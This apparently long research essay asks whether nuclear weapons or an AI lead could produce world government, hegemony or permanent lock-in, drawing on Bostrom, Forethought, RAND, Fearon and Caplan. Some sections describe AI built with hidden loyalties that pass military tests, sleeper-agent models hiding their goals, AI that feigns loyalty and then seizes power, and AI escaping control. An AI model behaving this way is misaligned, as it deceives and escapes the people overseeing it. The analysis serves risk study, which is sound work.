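Some writers after 1945 expected a world government much sooner, because of the bomb. Jebari and Adler (2025) report in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that the American political theorist James Burnham (1947) thought nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that alone controlled them. Bertrand Russell made a similar prediction in a 1950 essay, which *Is World Government Inevitable?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes. Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century either human life would have ended, population collapse would have thrown survivors back into barbarism, or one government would hold all the major weapons.

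These ideas had substantial public support. In a March 1951 poll that the same post cites, 49% of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with power over every country's armed forces, including their own, and 36% did not.

The political scientist John Herz gave the most careful reasoning in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). He thought people had accepted territorial states because these could protect them behind a "hard shell" of defended borders. Gunpowder had ended the protection that castles and walled towns once gave, and larger states had replaced them. He argued that the territorial state was losing its purpose in the same way, because bombers and nuclear weapons could pass over any border. Deudney, the advocate of mutual restraints between states, calls this family of arguments "nuclear one-worldism". He accepts its premise that even a small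 nuclear state can now destroy a large one, but not its conclusion.

Herz's analogy is incomplete. Gunpowder enlarged states because kings with cannon could knock down the walls of lesser lords and then govern their lands. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but are of little use for governing it, and a country that has them is very hard to conquer. Herz largely withdrew his forecast in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), after seeing new nations adopt the territorial state and old ones keep it.

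### Why deterrence took the place of a world state

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1987), in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government*, replied to the one-worlders that mutual deterrence can make anarchy bearable. Two countries that can each survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker have a strong reason not to start a war, even with no government above them. The one-worlders were in effect applying Thomas Hobbes's argument for the state to the whole planet, but Hobbes himself had noticed that anarchy hurts states less than individuals. A person without a government can be killed in his sleep, whereas a state can keep guard at all times, and its subjects can farm and trade even while their rulers are hostile to one another.

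Deterrence explains much of why nuclear weapons did not produce a world state. The weapons gave their owners a substitute for the protection that a world state would offer, and those owners were the countries whose consent it needed. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and the Baruch Plan, the American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed during those years. Nuclear weapons are also hard to make because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, so governments could slow their spread with inspections and treaties that left sovereignty largely intact.

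The peace since 1945 does not settle whether deterrence works or the great powers have been lucky. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one. If it had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 92%, so the peace is only about twice as likely under the lower figure. Over the next five centuries, however, a steady 1% annual risk would leave less than a 1% chance of avoiding a nuclear war, while 0.1% would leave about 61%.

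The one-worlders may be right that deterrence cannot last forever. But it could end in war instead of a world government, so their argument predicts a world government only if people form one peacefully before deterrence fails. Governments that feel safe enough this year have little reason to give up their armies to avoid a danger spread over centuries.

### Weapons that small groups could use

Deterrence works only on people who have something to lose. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if other people could also get the most destructive weapons. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is "easy nukes". Physicists could not have known in advance that a nuclear bomb would require rare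 and expensive materials. If people could have made one at home from ordinary materials, some of the world's billions would have done so, and no threat of retaliation would have stopped those who wanted to die or to kill everybody.

As an invented example, if nine governments each have a 0.1% chance of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.9%. If a million people could build the weapon and each has a one in a million chance of using it that year, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

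The hypothesis covers more than threats from small groups. Bostrom also describes a technology that rewards powerful states for striking first, one that gives many people reasons to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster, and one whose dangers nobody notices until it is too late. All these cases involve what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop their own citizens from doing dangerous things, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He claims that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make catastrophe extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He does not predict that the world will leave it.

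If nuclear weapons were easy to make, preventing their use would require surveillance more than a world army. Each government could police its own territory, but one that failed to do so would endanger all the others, so someone would need the power to intervene there. Whoever held that power would be a common authority, though perhaps one with no say in border disputes. Governments might agree to this more readily than to disarmament, because no great power gains when a terrorist group acquires a weapon that kills indiscriminately.

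### Which pattern AI resembles

AI resembles both nuclear weapons and easy nukes in some ways. Training the most capable systems takes vast amounts of compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips), so few companies and countries can do it, much as few can enrich uranium. But a trained model is a file, so anyone who gets hold of it can copy it and run it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. If such a model could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, it would come close to Bostrom's example. The group would still need a laboratory, materials and skill, so the model would remove only one of the obstacles.

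Jebari and Adler treat AI mainly as a problem between great powers, in which an arms race leads to carelessness and distrust prevents regulation. This seems right for the newest systems. The danger from small groups grows later, as the same abilities become cheap or someone leaks the model. Forecasters should therefore ask how many months or years a dangerous ability takes to spread from the first government or company to thousands of people, and whether defences improve in that time.

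AI also differs from both patterns in ways that weaken Kavka's reply. Deterrence depends on being able to strike back, and a country far ahead in AI might learn to find and disable its rival's forces. That would be closer to Bostrom's world in which striking first gives an advantage. A developer could also lose control of a system by accident, which the threat of retaliation does little to prevent.

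### Do the main theories of world politics agree?

Jebari and Adler argue that the case for unification does not depend on any one theory, because realism, liberalism and constructivism, the three best-known schools of international relations, all lead to a "world system of governance". By this they mean global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier.

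The argument from nuclear weapons comes from realism, which explains what states do mainly by their need for security. Wendt's argument from recognition comes from constructivism. Liberal theorists point to three trends that are supposed to reinforce one another. Trade makes war more expensive and creates a demand for bodies that settle disputes. International institutions are hard to set up but easier to maintain, so states go on using them. Democracies seldom fight each other, so the spread of democracy would let countries disarm.

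Jebari and Adler defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed the same every century, the chance of such a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84%. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would reduce the risk by making wars and arms races less likely and by helping countries act together against pandemics and climate change.

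One of the four objections they answer comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that unity would reduce the risk much. He argues that the United States has 4.2% of the world's people, so a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason as the US government to care about humanity's survival. They reply that the main gain would come from ending security competition, whatever the rulers cared about. Another objection is that the system might collapse. They answer that Wendt, Deudney and the liberal writer Francis Fukuyama each consider their own version stable, but this shows only that the three believe in their own proposals.

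The third objection is that a world system might come too late. Jebari and Adler expect one within a few centuries, citing the growth of trade from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022 and the founding of bodies such as the International Criminal Court. Fifty years is a short record for a forecast that long. Trade was also growing fast before 1914, and that did not prevent the First World War.

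The last objection comes from the realist John Mearsheimer, who thinks that oceans stop any state from conquering the whole world. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, drones, space-based weapons and cyberattacks have made distance matter less. Mearsheimer also argues that institutions only reflect the interests of powerful states, which will not submit to them. Jebari and Adler set this point aside because liberals dispute it, but this objection matters most for them, since their liberal route depends on institutions changing how powerful states behave.

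The schools also agree less than they appear to. Jebari and Adler found writers in each school who predict some kind of unification, but other members of those schools reject it. In Wendt's account, realists expect endless conflict under anarchy, while liberals expect states to cooperate *within* anarchy, and only if trade, institutions and democracy hold up. Jebari and Adler also count the liberal end-point, a union of states so entwined that war is almost unthinkable, as equivalent to a world state for their purposes. The two may well be equivalent for the risk of extinction, but not for the question of anarchy, because members of the union could still leave and nobody could force them back.

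Their answer about oceans leaves out nuclear retaliation, which is a more important obstacle to conquest. A would-be conqueror with modern fleets and drones could cross the Pacific but would still face that threat, and none of the technologies they list clearly removes it.

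## Judging whether the leader in AI could rule the world

Some writers think a large enough lead in AI could overcome even the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a superintelligence would improve every technology at once. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how an AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world.

Bostrom compared the gap between the leading AI project and the runner-up with the time an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expected the gap to be between a few months and a few years, as in past technological races. If the AI's transition takes days, the leader completes it before anyone else starts, but if it takes decades, several projects go through it together and none can dominate the rest.

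Bostrom also distinguished having such an advantage from using it. The United States did not try to rule the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thought governments hold back partly because they fear the costs, doubt they will succeed and disagree among themselves. He thought a superintelligent machine might not have these reasons.

### From the first AGI to a world government

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar applied Bostrom's idea to the organisation that builds AGI first. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that this organisation could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. The argument needs five premises, the last of which the two support only with examples:

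1. Alignment works, which means that developers can make an AGI reliably do what they intend.
2. The project that builds the AGI controls whom it obeys.
3. An intelligence explosion follows that is fast, lasts a long time and happens mostly inside the project.
4. Nobody else stops the project, or gets hold of its technology, in time.
5. The project can turn its technical lead into control over other countries.

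Their examples for the fifth premise include automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very quickly, disarming other military powers without bloodshed, and keeping rivals from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. They admit this is speculative. A project in this position could still give power away, for instance by publishing its models, but "that would be the project's choice".

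MacAskill and Hadshar do not present this as the most likely future. They also describe one in which progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up, and they call the note work in progress. They do think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely. The argument needs all five premises to hold, so someone could be confident in each and still doubt the conclusion. If each premise had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all five would hold about 17% of the time, or 3% if each had a 50% chance. These probabilities are invented, but even a 3% chance would be high enough to matter for an event of this size.

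### Who would give the orders

The assumption that AI will be aligned affects who would rule more than whether anyone would, since an AI that obeyed nobody could still end international anarchy. If alignment works, someone has to decide what the AI should do when its written instructions are unclear or need changing. MacAskill and Hadshar expect this to be the project's governing board by default. In a private company, the chief executive might decide instead, by outwitting the board, colluding with it or ignoring it.

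However, a company's board can direct an AI only while the company holds the computers the AI runs on, and its government has police and soldiers who can seize them. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore think a company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world. Its government could monitor it and step in once the danger was clear. A government project has no such authority above it. A consortium of governments would be stronger still, because it would have fewer outside rivals and could include every country that makes essential chip components.

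A company would have to avoid its own government's notice until it was too strong for that government to stop, and officials who had followed AI at all would be watching for this. A government project would only have to stay ahead of foreign governments.

### What a few months' lead is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every four months for every project. A project with a four-month lead then has twice the capability of its nearest rival, and this ratio stays at two as long as both progress at the same speed.

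Now suppose the leader's AI takes over research and makes its progress ten times faster. The rival needs another four months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes 40 months' worth of progress at the old rate, which is ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. In general, the ratio is 2^(*sL*/*D*), where *L* is the lead in months, *D* is the normal doubling time and *s* is how many times faster the leader is moving. With a doubling time of four months, it works out as follows:

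| Lead | Leader at normal speed | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 months | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 12 months | 8 | 512 | About 1 billion |

The bottom right-hand figure mostly shows that no such growth could continue for a year. Small changes in how long the speed-up lasts also change the ratio a great deal. If the leader runs ten times faster for one month and only twice as fast for the next three, it makes 16 months of progress, and the ratio is 16 instead of 1,024. If the leader then reaches a ceiling, a rival on the same path catches up four months later.

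It also matters what is doubling. One common measure is the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled people need for the tasks that it completes in half of its attempts. A thousandfold increase would take an AI from one-hour tasks to 1,000-hour tasks, or about half a working year. That would transform a research laboratory, but nobody knows how much military power it would add.

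### Would progress really speed up?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) is the most careful estimate so far of when AI progress would accelerate without any more researchers or computing power. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms.

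The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is how much better algorithms directly help or hinder the search for further improvements, *b* is how much more capable AI speeds up that search, and *c* is how much better algorithms raise capability. With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 0.8, so the growth rate falls unless companies keep adding staff or compute. If *b* rose to 1.4 because AI became a much better researcher, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

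Cunningham and colleagues then fitted the model to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. They found that AI progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. If that rate held over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly four times needed. They conclude that AI progress is not currently accelerating by itself, but that the gain per point has been rising and could pass 15% in the near future.

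The 9% is a rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the answer. Even a return above 15% might not last, because the elasticities can fall if laboratories run short of compute for experiments, good data, or people with the judgement to choose research questions. On this model, even AI that did all the research might not set off an intelligence explosion, because ideas could still get harder to find. The mathematician I.J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would "unquestionably" set one off.

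Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. An AI might improve very quickly at making AI training more efficient, where a computer can check the results in hours, but only slowly at running factories or planning campaigns. A leader with only narrow capabilities would have an excellent AI laboratory but few other advantages in trying to rule the world.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), by contrast, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If they are right, and the progress stayed within one project, that project's lead would extend to weapons, materials and medicine. But the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues list could slow this progress, and nobody has yet measured by how much.

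### Would the lead stay in one place?

Other developers currently catch up with the leaders quickly. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In the table above, a three-month lead at normal speed corresponds to a factor of 1.7.

That lag is a poor guide to what would happen during an intelligence explosion. It covers only released models, and a company whose AI was doing its research would have good reason to keep the best version to itself. Followers also learn from what leaders publish and sell, so they might fall further behind if the leader stopped doing either. But secrets leak, and judging by the three-month figure, the pressure to copy is strong.

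Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) looks at the same problem for whole economies. Countries have typically doubled their output about every 30 years, and if they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes do not change. The post argues that AGI could change this, because a country could turn output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster, so the larger economy would increase its lead.

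The post models an economy's size after *t* years as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting size and *k* sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. If two economies start at sizes 2 and 1 and *k* is 0.01, they reach 10 and about 1.7 after 40 years, so the larger is six times the size of the smaller. After 49 years they reach 100 and about 1.96, a ratio of 51. The post acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

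Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with partners. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share alone, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a leader that expected to double its output every year might accept the loss.

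Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle. Imitating technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods that American companies had developed. If the leader sells access to its AI, others can train their own models on its answers, and if it sells robots, others can take them apart to copy them. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell to German factories, which already have the workers and machines, so many of the new robots would end up in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or a coalition might, by extending today's export controls on chips.

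The best reply to the point about copying came from a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, who argued that people leak and spy at an ordinary human pace. If the leader made years of progress in months, stolen plans would be out of date before anybody could use them. The commenter thought even a small country could win with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. This argument is plausible for software but less so for anything that takes steel, land and electricity, because a foreign factory that copies last month's design still produces useful robots.

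*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, suggests that the leader may not need an intelligence explosion to gain a decisive lead. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations of two competing economic blocs under different assumptions, tracking the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. In some simulations, copying and slow investment closed the gaps. In others, even a modest early lead grew until the follower could no longer compete. This could happen without AI improving itself, either because using AI widely generated data to improve it or because the profits paid for more data centres.

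Sytsma also found that a follower gains far more by acting early than by waiting until the gap is wide, and that a lead built on use and investment is easier to slow than one built on self-improving AI. His model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, stays under control and can be deployed reliably, so it cannot estimate how likely dominance is. It shows only that dominance can come from more than one source.

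### From a technical lead to control of territory

Even a 1,000-fold lead in AI capability would turn into military power only as fast as factories and training allow. Suppose even the best AI designers need a year to double a country's drone output. A four-month head start would then give the leader 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as many drones as a rival that began at the same level. The leader's drones would also be better, perhaps much better.

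*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a similar point about the United States and China. Building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. To gain power from AGI, a country would have to use it to do specific, valuable things more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might sometimes fail. CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home. The last two could easily weaken whichever country was ahead.

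RAND's best-known work on the subject sets out eight futures. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, read the existing literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, former policymakers and other specialists. They chose the scenarios for the size of their impact and did not rank them by likelihood. They sorted them by who gains, and by whether several actors race closely to build AGI or one actor leads:

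| Who gains | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Democracies share AGI and deny rivals the chips | Washington controls AGI, as in the "unipolar" 1990s |
| Its adversaries | A new cold war between equals | China exports surveillance and wins influence while America turns inward |
| Neither | AGI spreads to many states and groups, and disorder follows | AI systems escape control and dominate world politics |
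| Nobody, because AGI is halted | An accident leads to a treaty that both great powers quietly evade | China fears falling behind for good and turns to military action |

Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor. But of their four scenarios with one leader, only the one where AI systems escape control comes close to a world government. In those where the United States or China wins, the winner becomes far more influential but other states survive. The scenarios cannot show that world government is unlikely, because Pavel and colleagues chose them based on what interviewees thought important. Still, specialists who set out to imagine extreme outcomes mostly imagined hegemony rather than world government.

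### Nuclear weapons and the AI leader

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons might keep the leader in AI from getting further than hegemony. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He points out that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on its size and wealth. Now a country that can certainly retaliate with them is safe from conquest however rich its enemies become, so economic dominance does not give a leader control over it.

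To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that it could do either. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If a rival has 200 weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per weapon it is about 82%, which still leaves almost one chance in five that the rival could retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

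The assumption that the weapons would fail independently is questionable, because a cyberattack that disabled the rival's command system could stop them all at once. AI might be very good at finding such an attack. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Governments can also cut their command systems off from outside networks and use codes printed on paper.

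Defence would be harder still, since missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past American border controls, and a frightened government could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way, or place them on the seabed. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

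Fearon also objects to the way people argue about superintelligence. If they can assume it has any power that physics allows, no defence is possible and there is nothing left to discuss, so he looks for things it could not do. He argues that it could not predict a general's coin toss, foresee wars that depend on countless unseen events, or make for a government the thousands of small decisions that turn an invention into a working army.

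Fearon allows one exception. He says he has no answer if AI could control the minds of leaders and the officers who guard the weapons, though he considers this fanciful. MacAskill and Hadshar rely on a less extreme possibility, that a superintelligence might manoeuvre other governments into doing what it wants without force. They disagree with Fearon most over whether cleverness can achieve this, and past wars and technologies offer little evidence either way.

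His argument is weaker on time, because his countermeasures take years to build and he assumes that states will notice the danger and respond. If a surprise came within months, they would have only what they had already built. But the great powers already have submarines at sea and mobile launchers on the road, and the attacker would also need time to build many new sensors and weapons. So speed helps the leader less than the factor of 1,024 suggests.

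None of this protects countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that the first army to use AGI well might take territory from them, and he cites Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If both he and Forethought are right, the leader might dominate most of the world's states but not the handful with nuclear weapons. This would be the strongest hegemony in history, but international anarchy would continue among the nuclear powers.

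Nuclear threats could also work earlier. MacAskill and Hadshar note that rivals might threaten war, or withhold chip-making components, until the leader shared its models. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome will accept more risk. A government that expected to lose its independence would care a great deal, so its threat of war might be believable even if it were the weaker side.

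That also makes mistaken beliefs dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders expect of AGI matters more for peace than what it can do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain a lasting lead, poses serious security risks for the United States. A government might therefore sabotage or attack a project that would never have let its owner rule the world.

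### What to watch for

The return to AI research is the most useful early sign. If credible estimates rise from 9% to above 15% per index point and stay there, the case for a fast explosion becomes much stronger. Better estimates would need data that only the AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

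The gap between the best models and their followers is harder to interpret. Concentration looks unlikely if open-weight models stay within a few months of the leaders, but the gap could also seem stable because a company has stopped releasing its best systems. Signs of this would include a developer using far more compute than its public products need, or announcing scientific results that no released model can reproduce. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast each bloc adopts AI, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its systems improve through use, because these could make a bloc dominant without an intelligence explosion.

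Factories and armies matter more than AI test scores for the last step, from leading in AI to ruling the world. A forecaster should look for robots that build more robots with little human help, a sharp fall in the time between designing a weapon and mass-producing it, and AI that helps to track submarines or mobile launchers. Governments would probably react to these developments, so new nuclear delivery systems, tighter isolation of command networks and a state takeover of a private AI project would each suggest that officials had begun to take the possibility seriously.

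## Judging whether rule by dominance would last

If one state or AI project came to dominate the world, Wendt's theory implies that any peoples it refused to recognise as equals would eventually break away, as subject peoples did from the empires in which most people lived in 1945. If he is right, a legitimate world state would eventually replace rule by dominance.

Other writers fear that AI could let a dominant power keep its rule in place indefinitely, a situation called lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. People die, forget and change their minds, but computers can copy a file exactly and check the copies against one another for errors. AI systems could therefore keep pursuing a ruler's goals long after the ruler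 died. This would require an institution strong enough to defend itself and AI that reliably does what its builders intend.

Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed it among the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". A better test is to ask what has ended despotic governments in the past and whether AI could prevent it.

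### What has ended despotic governments

The economist Bryan Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If the world was lucky, later dictators could learn from these failures.

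Popular rebellion was not the main cause in any of these cases. The economist Ludwig von Mises believed that dictators have to follow public opinion or the public will overthrow them. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argued that Mises had seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline dictators. AI would probably weaken rebellion further. It could read everybody's messages and identify organisers before a crowd gathered, and strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. Rebels might have AI too, but a ruler who dominated the world would try to keep the best systems from them.

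Dictators have had more to fear from their own soldiers and officials. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power within days in December 1989, once the army changed sides. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and that a few battalions can be enough to carry one out if nobody else intervenes. They worry mainly that advanced AI could replace soldiers and officials and be loyal to one person.

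They describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power:

- **Open loyalty.** An army replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict. The head of state then gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after. The systems pass the army's tests and obey him once they control its weapons.
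- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. They take over the army's machines, or secretly build their own.

None of this is possible with the AI systems of 2025, and open and secret loyalty matter most once armies and governments use AI widely. A group that took over the leading AI country might then control the rest of the world. It could also replace the people who had helped it, so nobody would be left to stage the next coup. But until machines can do everything, a ruler with an automated army would still depend on the engineers who repair it and the workers who make its chips, and some of them could defect.

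Caplan considered succession the key to a regime's longevity. Stalin's and Mao's successors both relaxed the regimes they inherited. A regime needs heirs who still believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it must either let its future leaders learn from those countries, which may destroy their faith in the regime, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face this dilemma, so Caplan warned against both technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards world government.

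AI might solve the succession problem because a system with fixed goals does not die or abandon them. But someone still has to decide what those goals require in circumstances the ruler never imagined. If the ruler's heirs can change the AI's instructions, they have a reason to fight over that right. If nobody can change them, nobody can correct a harmful instruction, which could ruin the economy the regime depends on.

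Competition from other countries has also brought down despotic regimes, including Hitler's. AI alone would not remove this threat, but conquering the world would. Competition would continue as long as other nuclear powers survived, so a leader would have to disarm or absorb them to rule permanently.

Economic stagnation weakens governments partly because they run out of money to pay their supporters and partly because their subjects can see that other countries are richer. AI could ease the shortage of money if it kept the economy productive without the population's willing work. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an extreme possibility in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Davidson and his co-authors compare the effect to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or mineral revenue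 instead of taxes tend to become less accountable to their citizens.

A world ruler could also survive stagnation more easily because no faster-growing country would overtake him. But stagnation would still be dangerous if the regime could no longer maintain its power stations, chip factories and robots.

### Could the ruler trust the AI?

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines has to be sure that the machines will obey him. Forethought's report on coups considers the possibility that a group seizes power using AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup might then succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. The ruler's subjects would still not be free. Automation makes such a betrayal more likely because it removes the people who could have noticed the problem or switched the machines off.

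People could also betray the ruler through the machines. He probably did not build the AI, so he has to trust that its developers did not give it a hidden loyalty. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Hackers are another danger, particularly if one AI project has designed most of the army's systems and they share a weakness.

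Identical systems also fail together. Suppose an army has ten units and each has a 5% chance of turning against the ruler in a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten turn on him is about one in ten trillion. If all ten run on copies of the same flawed system, the chance is 5%. Human soldiers fall between these two cases, since one mutiny encourages others. The ruler could reduce this risk by buying from several developers, but each would then have some of the power he wanted to keep for himself.

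AI could therefore protect a ruler from his subjects while leaving him exposed to the AI and its makers. This is a stronger objection to one person ruling forever than to domination itself lasting, because whoever or whatever replaced him would have the same tools.

### The arithmetic of permanence

If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, the probability that it is still in power after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Small differences in *p* become very large over time:

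| Chance of collapse each year | Collapses within 100 years | Still in power after 1,000 years | Even chance of collapse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 37% | About 690 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 90% | About 6,900 years |

A regime with a 1% yearly chance of collapse would seem secure to its subjects, most of whom would die before it fell, but it would be very unlikely to last 1,000 years. Taagepera's median of about 130 years before a large empire shrinks by half corresponds to a yearly chance of about 0.5% if the risk is constant. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a world regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, nearly eight times lower. The comparison is rough, because an empire can shrink while its government survives or keep its territory after its government falls.

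The risks from different causes roughly add up. Suppose, with invented values, that rebellion and stagnation each have a 0.5% chance of ending a regime in a given year, and that defection, succession and outside competition each have a 1% chance. The total is about 4% a year, which gives the regime an even chance of falling within 17 years. If AI removes every cause except succession, the risk falls to 1% a year, but the regime still has a 63% chance of falling within a century. To be permanent, a regime would have to eliminate every cause, including new ones that AI creates. If the only remaining risk is a 0.2% chance each year that the AI fails or turns on its ruler, the regime has an 82% chance of surviving the century.

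Over a long enough period, any constant risk will end a regime, so permanent rule requires the risk to keep falling. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the regime has about an 82% chance of lasting forever, because the risks shrink fast enough that their sum stays limited. If it starts at 1% and halves at the same rate, the chance is about 13%. The early decades therefore matter most. A new world regime would still be replacing its human staff, fixing its machines and dealing with its last opponents, and it might not survive this period even if the finished system would be extremely stable.

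According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a totalitarian regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change to become stable. The page calls this "a tall order".

In the chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. That could mean, for example, a 10% chance that one emerges and a 50% chance that it then lasts. He acknowledged that the figure involved guesswork, and he wrote long before today's AI. He also said that he had never lost sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

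### One government and no rivals

Permanence matters more the worse the government is. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good but lists several disadvantages. The most serious is that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation, whereas a bad state ruins only part of it.

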